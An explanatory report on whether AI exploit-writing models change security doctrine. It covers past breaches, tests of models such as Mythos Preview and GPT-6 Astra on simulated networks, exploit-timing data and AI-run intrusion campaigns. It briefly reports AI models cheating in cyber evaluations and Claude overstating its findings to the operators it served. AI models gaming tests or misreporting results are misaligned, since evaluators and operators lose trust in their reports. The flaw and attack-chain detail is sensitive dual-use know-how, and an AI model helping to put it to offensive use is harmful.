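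The intruders used a zero-day in Internet Explorer. Microsoft released a patch nine days after the announcement and admitted that it had known of the flaw since September. An earlier patch might have stopped this attack, but it probably would not have kept out intruders with these resources for long, since they could have looked for another flaw.

Google could limit how far an intruder got after taking over one employee's computer. Office networks at the time had strong defences at the perimeter but placed a good deal of trust in devices inside it. A laptop on the internal network could reach systems that nobody outside could, and so could anyone who controlled the laptop.

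Google's redesign, BeyondCorp, removed that privilege. Rory Ward and Betsy Beyer of Google described the design in a 2014 paper, *BeyondCorp: A New Approach to Enterprise Security*. Google keeps an inventory of every device it manages and gives each one an identifying certificate. Employees sign in with a password and a second factor. A proxy server in front of each internal application checks the person, the device and the device's condition before letting a request through. Access to one application does not give access to any other. Being in a Google office gives an employee no extra access, because Google trusts its office network about as much as the Wi-Fi in a café.

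When access requires a managed device, a stolen password is of little use without one. An infected laptop is still dangerous because an intruder can use it to do whatever its user is allowed to do, but the intruder cannot use it to reach everything else in the building.

The idea came from outside Google. The Jericho Forum, a group of corporate security chiefs, had argued since 2004 that the network perimeter was failing, and the analyst John Kindervag named the alternative "zero trust" in 2010. Google's contribution was to build it at the scale of a very large company, which took years. Before moving employees to the new network, engineers recorded their traffic to find out which of their applications would stop working. The move was still under way when Ward and Beyer published their paper, almost five years after the Aurora announcement.

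Few other victims of Aurora could have done the same. Google was rich, wrote much of its own software and had engineers to spare. It later began selling BeyondCorp, which makes the approach available to smaller firms but also gives Google a reason to praise it. No public count of intrusions before and after the change exists, so the argument for BeyondCorp depends mainly on the reasoning behind its design.

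### WannaCry and NotPetya (2017)

The US National Security Agency almost certainly developed EternalBlue, an exploit for the Windows file-sharing service. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked it on 14 April 2017, a month after Microsoft had patched the flaw. On 12 May WannaCry used it to spread to more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, encrypting files and demanding payment. The outbreak slowed that evening because a researcher found and triggered a kill switch.

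WannaCry badly affected England's National Health Service (NHS), though the NHS was not a particular target. *Investigation* (2017), by the UK's National Audit Office, reports in its revised edition that the attack affected at least 80 of 236 trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services. WannaCry locked 34 trusts out of devices. The other 46 were disrupted, some because they had shut down their own systems as a precaution. WannaCry also infected 595 GP practices. Five hospitals had to send emergency patients elsewhere, and the NHS cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments.

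The trusts received several warnings before WannaCry. In 2014 the government told them to plan their move off Windows XP, which Microsoft was about to stop supporting. In July 2016 two official reviews warned that a cyberattack could cut clinicians off from patient records, but the Department of Health didn't publish its formal reply until July 2017, two months after WannaCry. NHS Digital, the health service's IT body, sent alerts about the patch on 17 March and 28 April 2017.

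Most of the devices WannaCry infected ran Windows 7, although XP got much of the public blame. Installing the available Windows 7 patch at any time in the 59 days before the attack would have protected them. WannaCry is therefore the best example here of an attack that ordinary diligence would have stopped.

It is less clear that trusts could simply have been more diligent. NHS Digital had inspected security at 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed, but it had no power to make them act on the results. No central body checked whether trusts had acted on an alert. Some scanners had Windows XP built in, and only the manufacturer could update them. The auditors found no clear relationship between infection and inspectors' views of a trust's leadership. Infected trusts did tend to be large, and some trusts said that mergers had left them with many different versions of Windows.

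Two other measures would have worked without the patch. Trusts could have cut off their old scanners from the rest of the network, though this would have meant some manual work. According to the National Audit Office, managing the firewalls that faced the internet would have guarded organisations against infection whether or not they had patched. Microsoft had put the same protection into Windows XP by default thirteen years earlier, and it needed no new architecture.

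After WannaCry, the NHS mostly improved its existing security programme. It began checking whether trusts had acted on alerts, wrote to every board to demand that they catch up, and moved £21 million of its IT budget towards security at major trauma centres and ambulance trusts. This was a sensible response to an attack like WannaCry.

Patching alone would have been a poor defence against NotPetya, which struck 46 days after WannaCry. The attackers, whom the US and UK governments identified as Russian military intelligence, hid it in an update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many firms in Ukraine used for their taxes. From an infected machine, it spread to unpatched computers using EternalBlue and a related exploit. It also copied credentials from memory with a technique taken from Mimikatz, then used them with Windows' own administration tools to run on fully patched computers.

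One poorly maintained part of a network could therefore bring down a company that was otherwise careful. Raising patch coverage from 90 to 99 percent would have reduced the number of ways in, but it would not have limited the damage after a break-in. Separate administrator accounts and a segmented network would have limited that damage.

The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs, and put its losses at up to $300 million. Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* in 2018 that its IT staff had warned management before the attack about old software and, above all, the lack of network segmentation. Management approved and budgeted for a redesign. But the redesign did not count towards the bonuses of the senior people in charge of IT, and it made little progress. Unlike most NHS trusts, Maersk was free to change its own network and knew what to change.

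### SolarWinds and the zero-trust order (2020–2024)

SolarWinds makes Orion, a program for monitoring networks. In 2020 intruders working for Russian intelligence got into the company's build system and added a backdoor to Orion updates, which SolarWinds signed and distributed from March. Up to 18,000 customers installed an update containing the backdoor. The intruders went further into about 100 companies and nine US federal agencies. Nobody noticed until that December, when the security firm FireEye investigated a break-in on its own network.

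Faster patching would have made this intrusion worse, because the customers who installed updates promptly were the ones who got the backdoor. Such attacks are rare and no reason to stop updating, but this one shows that defenders cannot assume software from a known supplier is safe.

President Biden signed an executive order on 12 May 2021, five months after the SolarWinds intrusion was discovered, that told federal agencies to plan a move to zero trust. In January 2022 the White House budget office set goals for the move, due by September 2024, and much of what it required resembled Google's BeyondCorp. Agencies had to adopt a staff login method that a fake website cannot intercept, keep a full inventory of their devices, and encrypt traffic inside their own networks. Each also had to make at least one internal application safely usable over the public internet without a VPN.

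The federal chief information officer, Clare Martorana, said in September 2024 that the 24 largest agencies had met well over 90 percent of the goals, based on their own reports. In April 2024, GAO found that the government had completed 49 of the order's 55 leadership and oversight requirements. Those were largely tasks for the central bodies, such as issuing guidance, so GAO's count is weak evidence that an intruder in an agency's network would now get less far.

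A cheaper measure might have stopped this intrusion. In 2021 the US cyber agency CISA told Senator Ron Wyden that a firewall blocking Orion's connections to the internet would have neutralised the malware, and that it had seen this work at some victims. CISA cautioned that such blocking was not practical for every agency. It also would not protect against a future compromise of software that needs internet access, whereas zero trust would at least limit what that software could reach inside the network.

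## How far can announcements and laboratory tests be relied on?

Most of the organisations in the last section changed their programmes after an attack had harmed them. With Claude Mythos Preview, defenders had to decide earlier, based on a company's blog post about its own product, which few of them could try. Eight months later, outside tests have largely confirmed the jump in exploit writing, but hardly any of them involved a network that somebody was defending.

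### What Anthropic tested in April 2026

The most striking result, the 181 working Firefox exploits against two for Claude Opus 4.6, came from a narrow test. The flaws were all in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs code from web pages, and Opus 4.6 had found them earlier. The figures count successful attempts, so the same flaw can appear many times. Carlini and colleagues give the number of attempts only as "several hundred", so the exact success rate can't be calculated, but a ratio of about ninety to one is unlikely to be due to chance.

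According to a footnote, the target in the Firefox test was a program that mimicked one of the browser's processes without its sandbox. The sandbox confines a web page's code so that an attacker who takes over that code cannot reach the rest of the computer. Against a real Firefox user, the attacker would need a second exploit to escape the sandbox. Anthropic says Mythos Preview has also escaped browser sandboxes, in one case by chaining four flaws, but the company withheld the details because the flaws had not been patched.

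A second test used about a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz. Anthropic ran each model once on each of roughly 7,000 places where these programs take input, and graded the worst crash from one (a basic crash) to five (full control over what the program does next). Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 got no higher than level three, which each reached once. Mythos Preview reached level five on ten fully patched programs. That is about one run in 700, so a single attempt rarely gained full control, but an attacker can try more than once.

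Anthropic also ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Each copy worked alone in an isolated environment, focusing on one file, with little more instruction than to find a vulnerability. The search cost under $20,000 in total and found several dozen flaws, the most serious of which was 27 years old. OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps in the data that the other side has confirmed receiving, but it did not check where a confirmed range began. An attacker could send a starting number so far out of range that the arithmetic wrapped around, and OpenBSD then treated the number as both before the gap and after all the confirmed data. It deleted the only entry in its list, tried to attach a new entry to the deleted one, and crashed. Anyone who can connect to the machine can use the flaw to crash it repeatedly, but not to gain access.

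The run that found this flaw cost less than $50. Carlini and colleagues warn that this number makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody knew in advance which run would succeed. The same may be true of the $25 search behind wp2shell. The $20,000 is a better estimate of what an attacker has to spend.

The post also reports failures. Mythos Preview found flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it had not exploited any of them remotely, because of the kernel's other layers of defence. It did write nearly a dozen exploits that give full control of a Linux machine to someone who already has an ordinary account on it. It also wrote a remote exploit for FreeBSD unaided, using a 17-year-old flaw in the file-sharing service NFS, but the usual protections were missing there. The compiler had left out a guard value because the overflowing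 storage held whole numbers instead of text, and FreeBSD loads its kernel at a predictable address.

Anthropic's post gave less prominence to the experiment that matters most for patching. Anthropic gave the model a list of 100 known Linux flaws from 2024 and 2025. The model picked 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half. One of the harder exploits took under a day and cost less than $2,000. In a few cases the model referred to published instructions for exploiting the same flaw, so memory may explain part of its success.

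### What outsiders could not check

Anthropic withheld details of more than 99 percent of the flaws because they had no patches. It published hashes for some of them instead. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and once Anthropic releases the file, anyone can confirm that it is the one the company held in April. Carlini and colleagues concede that a hash does not show what a file contains, and that the files could be empty.

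Anthropic's claim to have found thousands of serious flaws was partly extrapolated from 198 of the model's reports that contractors had checked by hand. The contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 percent of cases. But Anthropic hired the contractors, and it normally sends them the flaws that look most severe, so the 198 were probably not a random sample and the remaining reports may be less reliable.

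### The sceptics' replies

Some people doubted that the bug-finding ability was new. The startup AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. If so, attackers already had much of this ability before April, and restricting Mythos Preview gave defenders less time than Anthropic hoped. AISLE's finding leaves room for doubt, though, because recognising a flaw that is already public is easier than finding it in a large body of unfamiliar code.

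Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, saw "no evidence" that it found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. The project had already used several AI scanners, which may have left little to find. Curl is therefore a poor guide to ordinary business software, which few people have examined so thoroughly.

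Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by a research group that tracks AI progress, largely accepts this part of the sceptics' case. Companies with access to Mythos disclosed a far larger number of serious flaws that spring, but they were also spending far more on looking for them. Epoch AI concludes that the model's clearest advantages in bug-finding are fewer false alarms and better identification of which flaws are severe. Both advantages save time for experts and would also save time for attackers.

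The sceptics have a weaker case on exploit writing. Some pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same spring, scored about as well as Mythos Preview, and that no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch. Epoch AI found that some of these comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, and that others relied on tests where both models scored close to the maximum. Using about fifteen tests combined, it estimated that the version Anthropic's partners received was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

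The missing sandbox was a fair objection to the Firefox figure. ExploitBench, a later test by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the company Bugcrowd, partly addresses it. The test uses 41 old flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and leaves V8's own sandbox on. Mythos Preview used 21 of them to run code of its choice, according to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). No other model did so with any of the flaws in the standard set-up, though one succeeded with two when run with proprietary software around it. The models received the patch for each flaw, and success meant taking over a browser tab. An attacker would still have to do more to take over the computer. Anthropic ran its own models on the test, but the designers verified the results.

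ExploitGym, a larger test, covers 898 software flaws. Given two hours per flaw and with the standard protections off, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases and Opus 4.6 did so in 15. The ratio of about ten to one is much smaller than the ninety to one in the Firefox test, but still large. Cheng and colleagues work for Anthropic, but both tests come mainly from university researchers.

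Other companies caught up within months. OpenAI reported a score of 100 percent on ExploitBench for GPT-6 Astra, a model it was about to offer to all paying ChatGPT users. The model scored 39 percent on a version of the test rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The newer flaws may be harder to exploit, or the model may have learned from public write-ups of the old ones. The 39 percent score is the better guide for defenders who want to know how exposed they are to a flaw patched last week.

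### The AI Security Institute's ranges

Exploits are one part of an intrusion. The attacker also has to find a way through the network, steal credentials and recover when something fails. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that does not sell models, tests these skills on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing attackers or defenders.

| Reported | Model | Range | Runs solved |
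|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview, early version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed |
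| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about twenty machines. There are 32 steps between first access and full control, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It could not finish Cooling Tower, a range based on an industrial control system, but it got stuck on the ordinary IT sections, so its failure does not show that industrial equipment was safe.

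Both ranges were easy in important ways. The designers had planted the vulnerabilities, the model started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. The AI Security Institute wrote that it could not say for sure whether Mythos Preview would be able to attack a well-defended system. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reported this as a finding that the model "can't reliably execute autonomous attacks on hardened networks". The institute had not tested a hardened network, so readers who were reassured by that line were wrong to think the model had failed such a test.

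Ten runs is also a small sample. Two equally good models would produce a gap like the one between three and six successes more than one time in ten. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* noted that GPT-5.5 scored 2 of 10 in the institute's first report on it, and it scored 3 of 10 a little later. The later version of Mythos Preview probably was better than the earlier one, because it also solved Cooling Tower, which no model had done before. Anthropic had not announced a new model between the two versions, so a test result can be out of date even when the model's name has not changed.

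The AI Security Institute also tracks the length of the tasks a model can complete with 80 percent reliability, measured by how long they take a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 its estimate was every 4.7 months. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, but the institute could not measure the margin well. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, on a deliberately small computing budget.

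### A hardened network (Zero Energy)

The institute's answer was a harder range without a planted way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on 1 December that two OpenAI models had beaten it in every completed run. (An unrelated fault cut short one of GPT-6 Astra's twelve.)

Zero Energy is the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes separate account systems for the corporate, management and research parts of the network, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software on the machines that looks for malicious activity. The models started on an attack machine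 with a network connection but no login. Their goal was to get the password hash of the research network's main administrator account, which gives control of that network's Windows machines.

The "five hours" in the title of Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) was the fastest run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. The models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen on its earlier ranges. A model can reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyber risk by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. The institute thinks its results support that rating.

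Several things made the range easier than it should have been. A router misconfiguration let the models forge connections that seemed to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected servers without first breaking into the machines on the outer edge. The test is therefore weak evidence of whether the models could have breached that edge. The institute also had to turn off Credential Guard, Microsoft's defence against Mimikatz, because it worked badly on simulated machines. With it on, some of the steps towards the administrator's password hash might have failed. The range's patches also dated from before September 2026.

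In other respects, Zero Energy may have been either easier or harder to attack than a real company. It had no cloud services, real users or forgotten old systems, so an attacker had fewer ways in but also less to sort through. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the institute calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because bigger budgets or better supporting software could improve it. The next version of the range will separately test an attacker outside the network and one who already has a foothold.

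The institute also switched off the models' safeguards, which customers cannot do. OpenAI says that in its tests, GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5 percent of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a real obstacle for a casual attacker, but a patient one can keep trying. However, OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to those it considers risky.

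On any range, a model can also score better than its skill deserves by finding a shortcut through the test. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists a July finding of cheating in all of the institute's cyber capability evaluations. In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview completed another 69 tasks by using a flaw other than the one the test had set. Some of these shortcuts show a kind of skill, because a real attacker could use any flaw that worked, but shortcuts that exist only in the laboratory would not help an attacker.

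### Tests with defences switched on

Zero Energy's machines had automatic protection, so the Astra models have beaten some defences, but nobody was monitoring them. Fifteen hours is long enough for a monitoring team to investigate an alert and disconnect a machine, if the intruder sets off an alert at all.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside tester Irregular, reports that the model scored 100 percent on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion it scored 52 percent, up from 51. It is encouraging for a company that pays for monitoring that evasion barely improved, though the model still succeeded at it about half the time.

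Irregular also reported no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, which seems to conflict with the institute's result for the same model. The two testers most likely mean different things by "hardened". Irregular's targets may have had the protections that Zero Energy lacked, or the model may have had less time. In either case, defenders can infer very little from the word alone.

Booz Allen, a consultancy that does much of its work for the US government, tested nine American and nine Chinese models on what it describes as a defended network. Each had an attack machine and typed commands one at a time, with no other tools. Only Claude Mythos got from first access to full control of the network. But according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*, adding some inexpensive software changed the models' ranking. Booz Allen's *The Offensive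 Frontier* (2026) accepts that testing a model in isolation understates the risk, since attackers will give it tools. The report also urges the US to speed up its spending on AI defence, which Booz Allen sells.

A defender that reacts during the attack seems to make a large difference. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* reports that AI attackers' success rate fell to between 0 and 55 percent when an automated defender closed ports and changed rules. This is a vendor's account of its own product, and the results run from complete protection to failure more than half the time. The AI Security Institute has been planning cyber ranges with active defences since April, and results from those would be stronger evidence.

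### How long before anyone can download it?

Refusals and monitoring help only while a model stays under its developer's control. Defenders' warning period lasts until an equally capable open-weight model is released, because anyone can download such a model, remove any safeguards and run it without supervision.

The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that these models trail the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, on short tasks. On cyber ranges, which test longer attacks, it matched only Opus 4.5, released the previous November. Open models may therefore lag further on long attacks, though the institute has few ranges and treats this as weaker evidence. Defenders cannot rely on price to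 deter attackers, since a full-length run on a range cost about $85 with either Claude model and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, and the testers then asked again.

A lag of four to seven months from the announcement on 7 April would put an open model at Mythos Preview's level between August and November 2026. The closest available test of that estimate is Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights were due at the end of July. The institute and its US counterpart, CAISI, found that month that Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability. Those models had moved beyond Mythos Preview by then, so the finding leaves some doubt about whether Kimi K3 had matched Mythos Preview.

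The wait may also be longer. The AI Security Institute warns that its measured lag does not predict how soon open models will repeat a jump as large as this one. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, as Epoch AI estimates, and open models keep to their old pace, the lag becomes 11 to 14 months and ends between March and June 2027. Cheng and colleagues, writing in May, expected models of this level to be widely available in six to twelve months, which gives much the same end date. These estimates are rough, but all are much shorter than the time the redesigns took in the earlier cases. Facebook took 33 months to encrypt its site, and Google was still moving its staff to BeyondCorp after almost five years.

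### What can a security team do with an announcement?

In April 2026, the wholesaler with the WordPress shop could not have known whether the thousands of hidden flaws Anthropic reported were real. It didn't need to know that to shorten its patching deadline, because the experiment with known Linux flaws was enough reason to expect exploits soon after a patch. If that had turned out to be exaggerated, the company could have gone back to a 30-day deadline with little harm done.

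Rebuilding the network is hard to undo, so the decision needs better evidence, and the announcement is less helpful here. The Firefox and OpenBSD results do not show how far an intruder would get from the shop's server towards payroll. Zero Energy comes closer, but its router mistake spoils the comparison at the outer boundary. The wholesaler's best reason to separate the two systems is still the damage NotPetya did to companies that had not separated theirs. The new tests add a target date for finishing the work.

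No announcement can show whether the company's own monitoring service would notice a model attacking its network. The company could find out by hiring testers to attack the network with a current model and timing how long the service takes to respond. It could use GPT-6.2 Astra's 15.4 hours as a rough upper limit for that response time.

Who has the model also matters. In April only Anthropic and its chosen partners had access to Mythos Preview, so the announcement was a forecast of what attackers might have later. By December a stronger model was on general sale with safeguards, and the National Cyber Security Centre was telling organisations to revisit their risk assessments. An assessment from the spring that assumed hardened networks were out of reach would be the first to revisit.

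## Have real attacks become faster and wider?

Attackers now exploit new flaws sooner than they did a few years ago, but most of the measured speed-up came before AI agents could run an intrusion. It is harder to tell whether attacks have also become more numerous, because the evidence consists mostly of individual cases. In several of those cases, ordinary precautions would have kept the attacker out.

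### Mandiant's average

The best-known figures for time to exploit come from Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm. Its researchers average the number of days from the patch to the first known attack, across the flaws from a given period that attackers exploited. An attack before the patch counts as a negative number of days.

| Flaws disclosed in | Average time to exploit |
|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 days |
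| 2020 to early 2021 | 44 days |
| 2021–22 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |
| 2024 | −1 day |
| 2025 | −7 days (estimate) |

Duo's *Time-to-Exploit* reports the first three figures. Help Net Security reports the fourth in *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* and the last two in *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

Patching deadlines can still work despite the last figure, because the average combines zero-days, which no deadline would have stopped, with flaws that attackers first exploited after the patch. Suppose attackers exploit ten flaws, nine of them starting ten days after the patch and one starting 160 days before it. The average is minus seven days, but a company that patches within a week avoids nine of the ten attacks.

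The share of zero-days in Mandiant's sample rose from 62 percent in 2021–22 to 70 percent in 2023, which lowers the average time to exploit even if nothing else changes. For 2021–22, the researchers thought attacks on already patched flaws might have slowed slightly while the average fell. The average also depends on how Mandiant treated seven of the 246 flaws from that period, which had no patch at all. Mandiant stopped counting at the end of the year for each of them, and Duo reports that without that cap the average would have been 20 days instead of 32.

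Even so, attackers probably did get faster at exploiting patched flaws. Of the 93 flaws in 2021–22 that attackers first exploited after the patch, 23 took them more than six months. For 2023, CPO Magazine reports that two out of 41 took that long. Attackers had had less time to exploit the 2023 flaws, but that is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

StackHawk (2026), a security vendor, cites Google's figures for flaws attacked after a patch was released: 12 percent were attacked within a day, 29 percent within a week and 56 percent within a month. A seven-day patching deadline would have come before about 70 percent of those attacks, and a 30-day deadline before 44 percent. The figures predate Mythos Preview, so attacks probably come sooner now.

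### The average crossed zero before AI agents arrived

Mandiant's average time to exploit turned negative in 2024, and in November 2025 Anthropic disclosed the first espionage campaign run largely by AI. In *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant's annual summary of its investigations, Kutscher (2026) writes that the firm does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI". Most successful intrusions still came from human and organisational failures.

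A surge in zero-days does not explain the change either. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, counted 100 zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, all within the range of recent years. Robinson (2025), in *Time to next exploit*, found that exploited zero-days appeared at a 46 percent higher rate from January to May 2025 than in 2024, but Google's full-year count in *Look What You Made Us Patch* rose by only 15 percent. The average may instead have fallen because attackers used other flaws sooner, or because investigators traced some zero-days further back. The published averages do not separate the two.

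The biggest speed-up in Kutscher's summary happened after the break-in. Criminals often specialise, so one group breaks into a network and hands its access to another, which may install ransomware. The median time before the hand-over fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's malware during the break-in. This change didn't require new AI, but it means a security team can no longer safely leave a minor malware alert until the next morning.

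If patching first was already an unreliable plan in 2024, the case for changing doctrine does not depend on how good Mythos Preview is, and nobody can use the fall in Mandiant's average to measure AI's effect.

### The Zero Day Clock

A public dashboard called the Zero Day Clock, by Sergej Epp of the security company Sysdig, shows a much steeper fall. Resilient Cyber reports that the dashboard's median fell from 771 days in 2018 to 84 days in 2021 and close to zero by 2023. Mandiant's average for 2018–19 was 63 days, about a twelfth of the dashboard's 2018 figure.

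Zero Day Clock and Mandiant measure different things. According to its method page, Zero Day Clock starts counting when a flaw appears in the US government's vulnerability database, which can be later than its public disclosure. It stops at the earliest date in any of several sources. That may be the day somebody posted demonstration code on GitHub, or the day the US cyber agency CISA added the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities. Neither is necessarily the day of the first attack. When the exploit came before disclosure, Zero Day Clock's median treats the gap as zero, so it cannot go negative as Mandiant's average did.

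Jericho (2026), in *Zero Day Clock*, found that the site's pages were inconsistent about whether the count ends with a real attack or with an available exploit. His larger objection is that the early data make delays look longer than they were. Hardly anyone kept lists of exploited flaws in 2018, and CISA's did not yet exist, so any CISA date for a flaw from that year must come from years later, however early attackers used the flaw.

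The newest figures have the opposite problem. A flaw disclosed in January 2025 cannot yet have a delay of 771 days, because fewer than 771 days have passed. The recent data also omits some flaws that attackers have not used yet but eventually will.

For 2024, the Clock listed 320 zero-days, while VulnDB, the commercial database Jericho works on, listed 89. Jericho has an interest in finding fault with free databases, but Google's count of 78 is much closer to VulnDB's. A late entry in the government database can make an ordinary flaw look like a zero-day.

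The Clock also predicts future medians, by fitting the curve

TTE(year) = a · e^(−b · (year − 2018))

to the yearly medians, where *a* is the level in 2018 and *b* the rate of decline. The medians for 2018 and 2021 alone imply a halving about every eleven months. The fitting method minimises squared errors, so the largest values have the most influence, and those are the early ones with the worst data. The site's prediction of a one-minute gap in 2028 is not something to plan around.

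### How many flaws do attackers use?

All these figures cover only flaws that someone has been seen attacking, which are a small minority. KnowBe4's *Great Patching Lessons To Learn From The Zero Day Clock* uses the Clock's data to put the exploited share at less than one percent, and cites an earlier CISA figure of four percent. Ezra and Zhang cite an estimate of about six percent. These numbers differ partly because the sources use different standards of evidence for an attack, and all of them miss attacks that nobody noticed.

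Even a public exploit does not guarantee attacks. Help Net Security reports that 72 percent of the flaws disclosed in 2023 that had a public exploit were not known to have been used in an attack. Mandiant also found no consistent link between when an exploit became public and when the first attack occurred. A team that rushes to patch everything will therefore spend most of its effort on flaws that would never have hurt it, though it often can't tell in advance which ones those are.

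If Ezra and Zhang are right that attackers ignored most flaws for lack of time, the share of flaws that attackers exploit should rise as exploits take less work to develop. Time to exploit could stay the same even then, because it doesn't measure how many flaws they use.

Patching also blocks only some of the ways attackers get in. Exploits accounted for 32 percent of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025 where it could identify the entry route. Phone calls that tricked staff, which patching does not prevent, accounted for 11 percent.

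### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people stepped in at a handful of decisions. Claude sometimes overstated what it had found, for example by reporting credentials that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

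Several security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont, doubted that the campaign changed the threat. The attackers had mostly used existing tools, and Anthropic did not publish the technical traces that would let other companies look for the same activity. Most of the targets also seem to have avoided a breach. The sceptics were right that the techniques were old, but the campaign was new in how little human labour it took. A group that saves most of its labour can attack more targets, even with old techniques.

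Too little is public about the victims to say whether faster patching or containment would have protected them. Anthropic ended the campaign by closing the attackers' accounts.

### Old weaknesses, worked through faster

Early in 2026 a Russian-speaking criminal used several commercial AI services to break into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. Moses presents this as a case of AI letting an unsophisticated attacker operate at scale. The attacker got in through management pages that were open to the internet and protected only by weak passwords, not through a new flaw. Closing those pages or adding a second factor would have helped, but patching would not.

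Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (September 2026) describes a criminal who broke into an organisation's cloud systems in the second quarter of 2026 and used them to launch a mass theft of credentials. Planning, building and running the operation took less than six hours, according to SecurityBrief Asia's coverage of the report. CyberInsider reports that the attacker combined an AI coding chatbot with a prompt and a set of prepared instructions for agents, which are programs that let a model choose and carry out its own next steps. Several agents working together can manage the scanning and handle errors that once needed a person.

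The organisation whose cloud systems the attacker took over might have limited the damage by restricting what those systems could do. The speed of the preparation made little difference to those whose credentials the attacker was after, because they never saw the preparation.

### PaperCut

The PaperCut campaign is the best-documented case so far, because the attacker's working files survived and two security companies studied them. PaperCut is printer management software that is common in schools and universities. Its maker released emergency patches on 27 August 2026 for two flaws that someone was already exploiting.

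Four days later another attacker, probably Russian-speaking, set up an empty workspace and downloaded the patched and unpatched versions to compare them. GreyNoise, which runs a worldwide network of decoy systems, reconstructed the timing:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 August, 14:44 | Attacker creates the workspace |
| 31 August, 18:39 | First break-in, at an organisation in Australia |
| 31 August, 21:00 | Full control of that organisation's network |
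| 1 September, 08:30 | Mass campaign begins, with 11 break-ins in 26 seconds |
| 1 September, 09:30 | 78 organisations breached |
| 2 September, 15:45 | Last recorded break-in |

The attacker used hundreds of agents running an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The agents ran in OpenAI's Codex software but did not use an OpenAI model. They broke into at least 440 PaperCut systems at 395 identified organisations in 48 countries. GreyNoise told SC Media (*PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents*) that the agents carried out the overwhelming majority of tasks autonomously. The attacker did not fully control the agents, which attacked organisations in Brazil and South Africa even though both countries were on the attacker's list of countries to avoid.

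Patching within three days would have stopped this attacker, because all 395 organisations had at least four days in which a patch would have protected them. A 30-day patching deadline would have left them exposed. The flaws still count as zero-days with a negative time to exploit, because someone else had exploited them before the patch was released.

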